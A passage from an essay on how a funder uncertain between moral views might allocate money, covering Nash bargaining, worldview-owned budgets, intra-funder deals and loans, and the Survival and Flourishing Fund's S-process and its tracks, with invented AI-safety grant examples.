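The formula also gives the same answer however finely the funder divides its moral views. If the funder splits the total view into two identical views with a credence of 0.25 each, their two bracketed terms multiply to give the original one. My Favourite Theory can give a different answer after such a split.

In simple cases, bargaining can support the common intuition that a donor torn between two projects should give to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor choosing between a poverty charity and an animal charity, both with constant returns. If the disagreement point is each view's worst outcome, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two views produce a 60–40 split of the money.

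Bargaining also resists fanaticism, since raising the stakes on an unlikely view only rescales its scores. But an unlikely view can still get its way completely if the likely view has far more to lose from failed talks. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in another, there are only two options, and failed talks would be exactly as good for the unlikely view as the likely view's favourite option. The unlikely view then gets its way completely if failed talks would set the likely view back further than giving in would, by more than 99 times what it loses by giving in.

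### The choice of disagreement point

Theories inside one person's head differ from countries negotiating a treaty in that there is no fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this disagreement point as something to choose because it gives sensible results. Depending on the choice, the amount for alignment research in the table ranges from $16.2 million to $34.0 million. When the disagreement point is spending nothing, the present-people view gets 402, less than the 440 it would have got from the three separate buckets, so a party that really controlled $30 million would refuse that deal.

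None of the three bargains funds medical AI, but its presence on the list can still change the outcome by changing the disagreement point. If the funder removes it, the present-people bucket in the budget split goes to incident reporting, and the split then scores 640, 350 and 190. No deal improves on this for one view without hurting another, so the split itself becomes the outcome, and alignment research receives $50 million instead of $21.7 million. When the disagreement point is each view's worst outcome, removing medical AI raises alignment funding from $16.2 million to about $53.8 million. The bargain that starts from nothing spent does not change.

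Nash's condition about removing unchosen options does not rule this out, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed. In effect, the other views were making concessions to the present-people view so that it would not fund medical AI. This would give a foundation's staff a reason to propose projects that their colleagues find harmful. The example also supports Sempere's complaint that trade between worldviews would depend on bargaining position. Such trade would still recover much of the value that he showed fixed buckets can waste.

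### One bargain or many

The result also depends on whether the funder bargains over its decisions one at a time or all together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Their example is Jenny, who has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and in common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more.

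| Combined choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, the two theories conflict both times, so under the formula she tosses a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on each theory. If she bargains over both together, she follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight. She lets the two die and funds extinction work, which scores 9 on each theory.

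Ideally, then, Jenny would bargain over every decision she will ever make, but that is impossible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller grouping of decisions looks arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right grouping is whatever plan the person can decide on now. On this view, Jenny should bargain over both questions together, since she can easily settle them at once, but not over all her future decisions, which nobody could settle now.

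The reply works well for Jenny but less well for a foundation, which could decide on one grant, a year's budget or a ten-year plan. Bargaining does worst when grantmakers decide on grants as applications arrive, as they often do. A foundation using the method would do better to bargain over a long-term budget first and then fit individual grants into it.

### Why the comparison with expected choiceworthiness is unsettled

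In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call the comparison an open question. The form of expected choiceworthiness they have in mind creates a common scale for the views instead of requiring one in advance. For instance, it can rescale each view's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on every view.

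This rival method is also unaffected by a tenfold change in the suffering-focused scores. In the $100 million example, it still gives all the money to alignment research, which scores 0.45 per $1 million, compared with 0.37 for incident reporting. So a funder who only wants to avoid arbitrary scales has no special reason to bargain. Bargaining adds a guarantee that no view ends up below the disagreement point.

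The rival has its own trouble with options nobody would choose. In another example from the 2019 draft, a grantmaker is unsure whether animals matter morally and receives four applications:

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

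With equal credences, disease eradication wins when only the first three applications are considered. Adding the rat experiment widens the range of scores on the all-species view from 10 to 70. This shrinks the scaled differences between the other options on that view, and cash transfers narrowly win instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the funder could set the scale without options that are worse than another on every view. A bargaining theorist has to take the same precaution when setting the disagreement point, so neither method has an advantage here.

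Apart from small worlds, their main objection to bargaining concerns risk. The formula treats a 60–40 split as equal to a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to the first charity and a 40% chance of giving it all to the second, because each view's expected score is the same. Donors who are drawn to splitting their money would rarely be as happy to toss a weighted coin, so the formula doesn't capture their reason for splitting. In practice this matters little, since a foundation can choose the split.

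The small-worlds problem is more serious, but Kaczmarek and colleagues note that expected choiceworthiness with adjusted scales has a version of it too. The remaining issue is fanaticism, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the most plausible reason for preferring bargaining. They are not sure that fanaticism is a mistake, and a funder who accepts that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can justify a grant has less reason to bargain.

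### Worldviews that own a share of the money

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend proportional shares by treating moral theories as owners, an idea that has earlier versions. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines sub-agents who are each certain of one moral theory and own shares of a person's time and money. If their priorities agree, they fund the same thing. If their projects undo one another, they look for a trade. If their projects are unrelated, each spends its own share.

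In one of Plant's examples, a donor has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritises reducing existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view that favours helping the global poor. Neither project affects the other much, so the donor splits the money 60–40.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a more detailed version, in which theories can trade money and working hours. Ownership gives different results from a lottery when a theory is risk-averse. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If failed talks lead to a lottery, and the health theory strongly dislikes the risk of getting nothing, the weighted Nash formula gives health only about half the money, whereas under ownership it keeps its 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose part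 of its share for being risk-averse.

Lloyd also replaces the Nash formula, which works only for theories in which a gamble is worth its average score. That excludes, for example, some theories that give extra weight to the worst case. Under Lloyd's rule, called Position Maximin, each party ranks all the deals that are acceptable to everyone and can't be improved for one party without hurting another. The parties then adopt the deal whose lowest rank from any party is highest. For example, if one party ranks three deals X, Y, Z, another Z, Y, X and the last Y, X, Z, they settle on Y, because nobody ranks it below second. The rule covers more moral theories, but it doesn't account for how strongly a party prefers its first choice to its second.

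Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant return to the Nash formula, with the budget split as the disagreement point and no weights. Credences already determine how much each view owns, so using them again as weights counts them twice. In the $100 million example, removing the weights cuts funding for alignment research from $21.7 million to about $12.4 million, and the scores are 475, 488 and 238.

Without the weights, however, the result depends on how many parties represent a view. If the funder divides the total view into two identical views with $25 million each, the total view's gain appears twice in the product. Funding for alignment research rises to about $20.8 million, although the funder's beliefs have not changed. The weighted formula avoids this problem but counts credences twice, so a funder has to accept one problem or the other.

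Ownership also raises the question of whether the parties would pay for moral research. Plant describes a philanthropist with 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours poverty relief, who suspects that further study would bring both to 50%. The study would then shift money from the poverty sub-agent to the AI sub-agent. In Lloyd's model both would pay for it, because each is certain of its own theory and expects the research to confirm it. This is the sensible result, but it depends on giving the parties beliefs that the funder knows can't all be true.

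### Deals inside one funder

Once each worldview has its own budget, the simplest deal is a compromise, in which two worldviews pool their money on a project that neither ranks first. If their budgets are equal, returns are constant and neither worldview's favourite project matters to the other, then neither loses by pooling as long as each rates the shared project at least half as good per dollar as its own favourite. For example, two worldviews that would otherwise fund alignment theory and consumer protection might jointly fund research on detecting deception in AI systems.

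In the $100 million example, incident reporting is less than half as good as each view's favourite on both the total view and the suffering-focused view. Those two views would therefore lose by pooling their money on it, and no deal between either of the other pairs would help both parties. All three views gain only when they move together, so a foundation whose programme heads negotiated in pairs would miss this deal. The three-way deal works because each change also benefits a view that isn't funding it. When the total view's bucket moves from alignment to incident reporting, for example, the suffering-focused view gains 5 points per $1 million and the present-people view gains 1.

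A trade requires less common ground, because each side gives up something that the other finds harmful. Suppose the total view's bucket would fund a campaign for a long pause in AI development, while the present-people bucket would fund one to speed up approval of AI medicine and the technology behind it. The campaigns would partly cancel each other out. If both sides drop them and fund security at AI laboratories instead, each can gain even though neither ranks security near the top.

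With an offset, one side keeps its project but pays to undo the harm the project does by another view's standards. In the example, $50 million of alignment research is 100 points worse by the suffering-focused view's standards, and $10 million of suffering research would make up for that. But moving that $10 million loses 90 points by the total view's standards, and suffering research does the total view no harm, so the other side has nothing to offset in return. If the total view's side were self-interested, it would therefore want something else, such as support for its preferred candidate when the foundation next hires a grantmaker.

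A wager moves money between worldviews depending on what happens. If the total view's staff expect transformative AI by 2032 and the staff of a global health bucket doubt it, the first group could take extra money now and promise the second a larger sum if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Both would expect to profit. Such a bet needs a factual disagreement, which Lloyd's model rules out because every party in it has the same evidence.

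Other wagers can benefit both sides even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose there is an even chance that evidence next year will show AI advancing very quickly. If it does, $1 million of alignment research is worth 10 points on one view and $1 million of health work is worth 2 on the other. If it doesn't, the figures are 2 and 6. If each side spends $10 million on its own cause, the expected totals are 60 and 40 points. If they instead agree to put all $20 million into AI in the fast case and into health in the slow case, the totals rise to 100 and 60. Karnofsky's imagined agreement between long-termists and near-termists, which moved money according to the level of risk, works similarly.

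Programmes that serve different worldviews under one funder also share an interest in its reputation, staff and donors. If the AI programme paid for a misleading advertising campaign, the scandal could drive away the health programme's donors. The health programme therefore has reason to object, and the AI programme has reason to listen, even if the campaign looks worthwhile by the AI programme's own standards. The same pressure can push out unusual but valuable work, such as research on suffering in digital minds. Sharing a funder also helps to enforce other deals, since a programme that breaks a promise may lose the cooperation of the others.

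### Lending money to AI work now

A bucket for global poverty or animals could lend to the AI bucket now and receive more later, when AI safety needs less. If companies are about to build transformative AI, early decisions about its design and regulation may be hard to reverse, and safety money that arrives ten years later could be nearly worthless. Work on poverty and factory farming will probably still need money then.

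Lloyd gives a numerical example of such an exchange. Two theories have equal credence, and each has 50 units of money to spend now and 50 later. One theory's best project is available only now, and the other's only later. Each project is worth 10 points per unit spent according to the theory that favours it and 1 according to the other. A fallback worth 2 points per unit according to both is available in both periods. Without a deal, each theory's money goes to the fallback when its best project is unavailable, and both end up with 750 points. If all the money goes to the first theory's project now and to the second's later, both get 1,100.

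Real lenders may have more to lose by waiting. Coefficient Giving expanded its health funding in 2026 because it expected money to save more lives now than later, which is a reason not to lend from a health bucket. Funders who hold the present-people view also have a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they might pay for some of this work without asking for repayment.

The borrower may fail to repay. If another emergency, such as an engineered pandemic, arises when the loan is due, staff who put extinction risk first may sincerely think that dealing with it matters more than repaying. If AI progress stalls instead, donors may cut the AI bucket just when its debt is largest. A single foundation can enforce repayment more easily than separate donors can, but only if its leaders still respect the lender's claim.

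That claim is weakest when the funder loses confidence in the lending worldview. Lloyd argues that a person shouldn't be bound by the "dead hand" of credences they no longer hold. In Lloyd's model, each new decision depends on the deals the theories would have made if the person had always had their present credences and evidence. Suppose a present-people bucket with a credence of 0.3 lends $10 million to AI safety and is due $15 million in 2031. If the credence has fallen to 0.1 by then, the bucket is treated as if it had owned and lent about a third as much, so it receives about $5 million.

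The rule can also help the lender. If the credence rises to 0.5, the same reasoning gives the lender about $25 million, so if the credence is equally likely to move to 0.1 or 0.5, the expected repayment is still $15 million. An ordinary loan agreement would never pay more than the $15 million promised. If the funder kept that limit but still cut the repayment when the credence fell, the lender would expect only $10 million back, with no interest for waiting.

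Lloyd's rule is reasonable for one person who has changed their mind, because nobody else loses money. In a foundation, though, the lender's grantees went without money they could have used, and the loan itself may have influenced the change of mind, because AI funding pays for researchers and conferences that can persuade the foundation's staff to take AI risk more seriously. A health or animal programme asked to lend would be wise to have the repayment fixed in dollars, whatever the foundation later believes, and guaranteed by the donor.

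## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: separate evaluators for separate values

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so a funder has to guess what they would pay for. It can guess less by asking real people with different values to direct its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, works this way. Its first round, in late 2019, distributed about $2 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million. Roughly $29 million of that was for AI work, about a twelfth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

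### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, because software simulates what would happen if the donor delegated money to different people. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains, each round has four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders. A round runs as follows:

1. Each recommender reads the applications and draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is worth nothing, and the shape of the curve in between.
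2. The recommenders discuss the applications in several long meetings and revise their curves. The software points out where they disagree most.
3. The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much it values letting that person direct another dollar.
4. The software hands out the money in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender with the highest remaining value on the funder's curves, who passes it to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own. The software updates the curves and repeats.
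5. The funder looks at the result and decides what to pay. It can change any grant or make others.

If a curve is a straight line, the next dollar after an applicant has received x dollars is worth

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/m),

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar and m is the amount at which money stops being useful. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to direct and gives two applicants the same v₀. One could use up to $1 million and the other up to $200,000. The software spends until the next dollar is worth the same at both, so the first applicant gets $250,000 and the second gets $50,000. If the second had convinced the recommender that it too could use $1 million, each would have got $150,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot.

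Unlike expected choiceworthiness, the process doesn't require anyone to compare one recommender's units of good with another's. If a recommender multiplies all their values by ten, their ranking of applicants at each step and the amount they direct stay the same. The funder still has to decide how much to trust each recommender, much as a funder splitting its budget between worldviews has to set a credence for each.

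Funding from any source also moves an applicant down every recommender's curve. If one recommender has already funded a project that a second one likes, the second can spend elsewhere. Recommenders can end up funding their fourth or fifth choices because others have funded their first three.

### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that the S-process tends to back "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", rather than only things that excite every recommender. It added that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion.

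This is nearly the reverse of a unanimity screen, under which a single objection blocks a project. Both rules are vulnerable to one person's mistake. Suppose twelve recommenders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Likewise, if each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, the screen will reject it 46% of the time. The S-process is the better rule when missing a good grant is worse than making a bad one. Discussion should reduce both kinds of error, since recommenders can point out facts that others have missed.

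The second round of 2021 gives some evidence for using several evaluators. Six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was one of them, each would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled it alone, because they didn't see enough worthwhile projects. Together they found uses for nearly all of it. This fits Karnofsky's argument that returns diminish within any one worldview, though it doesn't show that the extra grants were good.

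A rule that rewards enthusiasm can overlook projects that many people like moderately. By 2024, SFF had added a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the curves of all the real recommenders, giving each person equal influence. In that year's round, three organisations (Pour Demain, The Future Society and the History Lab at Columbia University) got nothing from any human recommender but a total of $194,000 from the synthetic one. Each human recommender preferred to fund other projects, but the three did well enough on average to receive money. Incident reporting in the $100 million example is similar, because it is the second choice under every view.

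The averaging needs a common scale, so the software adjusts each person's numbers to create one. This method is closer to expected choiceworthiness with rescaled scores than to the rest of the S-process. It determined where about a tenth of the money went in 2025.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the S-process makes it very easy to fund a project that most of the group considers harmful. A recommender who thinks a project is terrible has the same effect on the outcome as one who thinks it is mediocre, because neither funds it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides because any one of several people can act alone.

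In practice, recommenders did influence one another. Several wanted to fund organisations that their colleagues thought harmful, and many of those organisations received nothing. Recommenders could also issue an ultimatum as a last resort, and Mowshowitz believed someone would have done so if one particular organisation had been about to get money. Recommenders who objected to a grant could therefore stop it only through persuasion or a threat, so a quiet recommender's objection counted for little.

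He also noticed that recommenders could gain by acting strategically. Suppose two recommenders each direct $10 million, and both most want to fund the same $10 million project. If both are honest, each pays half and has $5 million left for a project that only they like. If one understates the value of the shared project, the other pays for all of it, and the first has $10 million for their own favourite. Mowshowitz thought everybody had resisted such temptations, but a fund can't count on that in every round when millions of dollars are at stake.

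Another weakness is that recommenders may understate how much organisations differ in value. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates should vary by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered values that far apart. With straight-line curves, if a recommender gives one applicant a first-dollar value 100 times another's, the second gets nothing until the first has 99% of what it could use. If the ratio is two to one, the second starts receiving money when the first is half funded. Closer values spread grants more widely and stop speculative projects with huge claimed benefits from taking everything, but they also make the curves more like rankings than real estimates of value.

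Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers, which would make their objections visible to everybody. He also wanted the software to start by funding whatever most recommenders would support if each controlled the whole budget. Recommenders would then not have to spend their own shares on popular projects, so they would have no reason to understate those projects' value.

If negative numbers could reduce a grant, a recommender would have a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a rival's favourite, to free the money for something else. Mowshowitz admitted that every mathematical fix he had considered created terrible incentives. He also thinks people are generally too ready to forbid things, which is a reason to tolerate some grants that the group dislikes.

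SFF's later rules address part of the criticism. Under an earlier rule, a grant that one recommender opposed would still go ahead, but SFF would leave it off the public list. The 2021 recommenders unanimously dropped the rule, because staying silent about a listed grant would have looked like approval. SFF now publishes such a grant with one asterisk if one recommender wants to disown it publicly, and with two if more do. The averaged recommender also gives some weight to broad support. Mowshowitz returned as a recommender in 2024 and 2025.

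### The $100 million example

Suppose the invented funder appoints one recommender for each worldview and gives them $50 million, $30 million and $20 million to direct. Because returns are constant, each recommender puts everything into their favourite project. The result is the same as splitting the budget into buckets, and incident reporting gets nothing.

Suppose the funder moves $10 million to an averaged recommender and reduces the other three in proportion. The software puts the views on the same scale by dividing each view's scores by its highest score. If it counts negative scores as zero, alignment research averages 0.50 and incident reporting 0.44, so the extra money goes to alignment. If it keeps the negative scores, alignment falls to 0.43, slightly below incident reporting, which gets the money instead.

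| Version | Alignment research | Medical AI | Suffering research | Incident reporting | Scores on the total, present-people and suffering-focused views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three recommenders | $50M | $30M | $20M | $0 | 370, 440, 100 |
| With averaging, negative scores counted as zero | $55M | $27M | $18M | $0 | 433, 436, 70 |
| With averaging, negative scores kept | $45M | $27M | $18M | $10M | 373, 446, 120 |

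Keeping the negative scores makes the averaged version slightly better than the plain one on all three views. Without them, the suffering-focused view loses almost a third of its points, because its objection to alignment research is left out of the average. The example supports Mowshowitz's proposal, although a small change in the scores would reverse the choice between alignment and incident reporting.

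### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a Freedom track and a Fairness track, each with three recommenders who particularly care about that value. They run alongside a Main track with six recommenders. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. AI could help or harm both values. For example, it might give more people access to opportunities, or make it easier for a government to control its citizens.

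SFF has separate tracks because it thinks a panel that looks for consensus may neglect both values. It thinks everybody would benefit from both, but that in current politics each tends to be championed by either the left or the right. SFF wanted strong supporters of each value to apply, and to have their applications read by people who share that value. It says the tracks are not for left-wing or right-wing causes in general.

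This is an argument against unanimity, but it differs from the arguments for worldview diversification. A recommender on the Fairness track might hold the total view, the present-people view or neither. Two people who both care about freedom can disagree about whether preventing extinction matters because of future generations. The tracks make it more likely that somebody will speak for a neglected political value, but any variety in population ethics depends on whom SFF appoints.

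The next table compares SFF's estimates with the amounts each group recommended. The 2024 figures come from the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 recommended | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3–10M | $11.78M | $6–12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom | $1–3M | $3.29M | $2–4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness | $1–3M | $2.26M | $2–4M | $1.80M |
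| Averaged recommender | none given | $1.69M | none given | $3.58M |
| **Total** | **$5–15M** | **$19.01M** | **$10–20M** | **$34.33M** |

Freedom's share of the total rose from 17% to 41%, while Fairness's fell from 12% to 5%. In 2025, the average Freedom recommender directed about $4.7 million and the average Fairness recommender $0.6 million. We can't tell why from the totals alone. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom recommenders more, or they may have found more projects they thought could use large sums. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors.

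SFF warns that the 2025 recommenders often funded projects outside their own track. Applicants could flag their projects for either track or both, but recommenders could fund any eligible project. Projects flagged for freedom, including those flagged for both values, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to projects without the freedom flag. Projects flagged for fairness received $14.31 million, about eight times what the Fairness recommenders directed.

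The tracks therefore have no fixed shares, and a supporter of fairness could not rely on even the bottom of the $2–4 million range. But the money could move to wherever Tallinn and the recommenders saw the best opportunities that year, which avoids the waste that Sempere found in rigid annual budgets.

### Grants with support from every track

SFF publishes how much of each grant came from each track, so readers can roughly estimate how many grants would still have been made if every group had to approve them. The 2025 list has 88 grants.

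| Tracks that contributed | Grants | Amount | Share of the total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | $4.3M | 12% | FAR AI, METR, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |
| Main and Freedom only | 37 | $21.6M | 63% | AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SecureDNA |
| Fairness and one other | 9 | $3.0M | 9% | Centre for the Governance of AI, ILINA Program |
| One track only | 33 | $5.5M | 16% | SecureBio, MATS Research, AI & Democracy Foundation |

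The amounts include money from the averaged recommender. Of the grants supported by all three tracks, the largest was $919,000 to FAR AI, a technical AI safety organisation. The other eight went to CivAI, Forethought Research, METR, the Mindstream Project, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Secure AI Project, Tarbell and an AI safety group at the University of Toronto. Even among these nine, the shared support was small, as none received as much as $50,000 from every track. CivAI, for example, got $391,000 from Freedom but only $5,000 from Fairness.

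The round's eight grants of more than $1 million make up a third of the money. Main and Freedom both supported all eight, and Fairness supported none. They include $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Grants that only one track supported are smaller on average but more varied. Main alone gave $754,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and $289,000 to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. Freedom alone gave $83,000 to Compassion in Machine Learning, and Fairness alone gave $170,000 to a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

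The 12% figure depends heavily on the Fairness track, which had little money to distribute. If the test required support from only Main and Freedom, 46 grants with about three-quarters of the money would pass. The 2024 result was similar, with all three tracks supporting three of the 80 grants, which together made up 10% of the money. FAR AI and Tarbell had support from all three tracks in both years.

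A track with a zero in the table did not necessarily object to the project. Its recommenders may have liked the project but preferred others, or found that someone else had already paid for it. They may also have only skimmed the application, which is all SFF requires for each eligible one. Conflicts of interest can also affect the amounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, got $1.56 million from Freedom and only $46,000 from Main. Two of the six Main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute, and under the rules of the 2021 round they could not have funded it themselves.

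The count also makes agreement look broader than it was, because a track counts as contributing if just one of its recommenders does. Support from all three tracks may therefore come from only three of the twelve people. The list also leaves out rejected applications, some of which every track may have found acceptable but not exciting.

Asterisks are a better sign of an objection. Only two grants had them in 2025, together worth 2% of the money. One recommender disowned a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology, and at least two disowned a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a fertility company. A strict screen that required a contribution from every track would have passed 12% of the money, while a weak one that blocked only disowned grants would have passed 98%. The weak screen in the $100 million example would probably pass a share between these, because a recommender can think a grant slightly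 harmful without wanting to say so in public.

The tracks can also hide moral differences among individuals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering, got $83,000 from Freedom, $117,000 from the averaged recommender, and nothing from Main or Fairness. No track represents a suffering-focused view, but the organisation could still get funding if only one or two people valued its work.

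### Animals, climate and human enhancement

The S-process can fund only what someone on the panel values. In 2021, no animal welfare charity applied, and Mowshowitz wrote that he would have treated one as irrelevant to the round's aim of improving the long-term future. He believed most of his fellow recommenders thought much as effective altruists do. A panel of six people with similar priorities can provide less moral variety than two carefully chosen buckets.

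For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also set up separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, in addition to its Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It estimated $10–20 million for the Main track and $2–4 million for each of the other tracks and rounds. It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

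Each themed round has its own recommenders with relevant expertise, and only they review its applications. The themed rounds are therefore more like buckets than the tracks are, because a main-round recommender who cares only about extinction can't move the animal money to alignment research. But all the money still comes from Tallinn, so he could end a round or refuse a particular grant, just as Good Ventures could withdraw from wild animal welfare.

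SFF's moral reason for the animal round is that its mission covers all sentient life, and it is highly confident that animals are sentient. It also has a strategic reason, since it thinks the way people treat animals now could influence the values of future AI systems. The climate round is partly about AI as well, because AI may speed up clean energy while using more electricity. Both rounds accept applications with no connection to AI.

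The enhancement round covers technology that would make people more capable, especially more intelligent, and philosophical research on how to use it. SFF hopes this would help humans keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it. Many people object morally to enhancing human intelligence, so a funder that gave each of them a veto would probably not run such a round.

To be sure of consideration in any round, every applicant still needs a Speculation Grant, an advance approved by one of SFF's trusted "speculators". Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. SFF has no specialist speculators for particular tracks or themes, although it asks its speculators to keep the new aims in mind. A project that appeals only to an unusual moral view could therefore fail before the recommenders most likely to support it consider it. A recommender can add such a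 project to the round, but SFF says this is rare.

The same method can serve donors who disagree with one another. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform where funders choose which evaluators to rely on and share the cost of projects that several of them like. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop the S-process, and the platform has completed its first round. Funders keep control of their own money and can leave at any time, so a donor with a minority view doesn't depend on someone like Tallinn to give that view a budget. But each donor has a reason to wait for the others to pay for a popular project, the same temptation Mowshowitz noticed among recommenders.

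## AI safety work that a unanimity screen rejects and other methods fund

A weak unanimity screen blocks only projects that are harmful according to at least one moral view, while a strict screen also blocks projects that are worthless according to at least one. The difference matters in AI safety because many apparent moral objections are really indifference. For example, someone who counts only human welfare may think it pointless but harmless to train AI models to give weight to chickens' welfare.

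The $100 million example already includes alignment research and research on AI-caused suffering. The next table adds invented scores, per $1 million, for research on the welfare of AI systems, a campaign to slow AI development, and training that makes AI systems consider animals.

| Project | Total view | Present-people view | Suffering-focused view | Weak screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
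| Alignment research | 10 | 4 | −2 | Fails | Fails |
| Research on preventing extreme suffering | 1 | 0 | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| AI welfare research | 2 | −1 | 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Campaign to slow AI | 7 | −6 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Training AI to consider animals | 1 | 0 | 4 | Passes | Fails |

None of the three new projects ranks first under any view, so if returns are constant, the funder will not pay for any of them from its three buckets. In practice returns diminish, so the funder will eventually spend some of each bucket on that view's second and third choices.

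### Alignment research

Someone who objects to alignment research must care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and must also expect the research to make terrible futures more likely. Gloor estimates that giving more weight to suffering changes a funder's priorities only if they consider preventing extreme suffering about 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times. These figures are very rough because happiness and suffering have no natural units. But someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness will probably still want humanity to survive, unless they are pessimistic about the future.

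The belief that preventing extinction makes space settlement more likely is harder to defend for alignment than for other work against extinction, because an AI outside human control would probably settle space anyway. Gloor thinks a pandemic or nuclear war would have at least an 80% chance of only delaying settlement, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all of these catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely, which a suffering-focused funder might regret. It would also avoid a recovery that could leave the world with worse values or more hostile governments. Gloor thinks the first effect is larger, but has little confidence in this.

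A suffering-focused veto is therefore more likely to block biosecurity grants than alignment grants. It might stop a grant like the $1.5 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for SecureDNA.

Grantmakers can also weaken the objection by choosing alignment projects carefully. Gloor expects the field to be neutral or slightly good by suffering-focused standards if researchers pay little attention to near misses, and very good if they work hard to avoid them. Building corrigible systems, which let people correct them or switch them off, helps by leaving more time to notice a mistake. It also helps to avoid giving early systems a complete specification of human values, since an error in it could be disastrous.

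Most of the other methods fund alignment research. It is the first choice for the total view's bucket, and most delegates in the moral parliament would rather fund it than leave the money unspent. In a bargain, funding a little suffering research can make up for the harm that alignment research does on the suffering-focused view.

Alignment research also has many funders. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, though not all of it is for alignment. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

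### Suffering-focused writers who decline to object

The Center for Reducing Suffering likens work that only prevents extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery with some astronomically bad outcomes. People disagree about whether to buy more tickets, but reducing the worst risks makes the average ticket better. A suffering-focused funder could accept this comparison and still veto work that only prevents extinction, though several writers who share that funder's moral concerns advise against such a veto.

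Gloor supports a compromise mainly because other people want to go on living and want the world to continue. Gloor holds that morality includes a duty to respect those goals as well as care for those who suffer, and that this duty rules out welcoming extinction. Another reason is that many people who study population ethics end up strongly opposed to extinction. In return, Gloor argues, people who want to prevent extinction should offset some of the expected harm by funding work against extreme suffering.

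There are also practical reasons not to try to increase extinction risk. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that doing so would badly damage the reputation of efforts to reduce suffering. Gloor adds that if sabotage were acceptable, even people who share the same values would have grounds to sabotage each other. Two people could agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, and still disagree about whether the future will be good. If that disagreement justified one of them in undermining the other's work, nobody could cooperate on anything uncertain.

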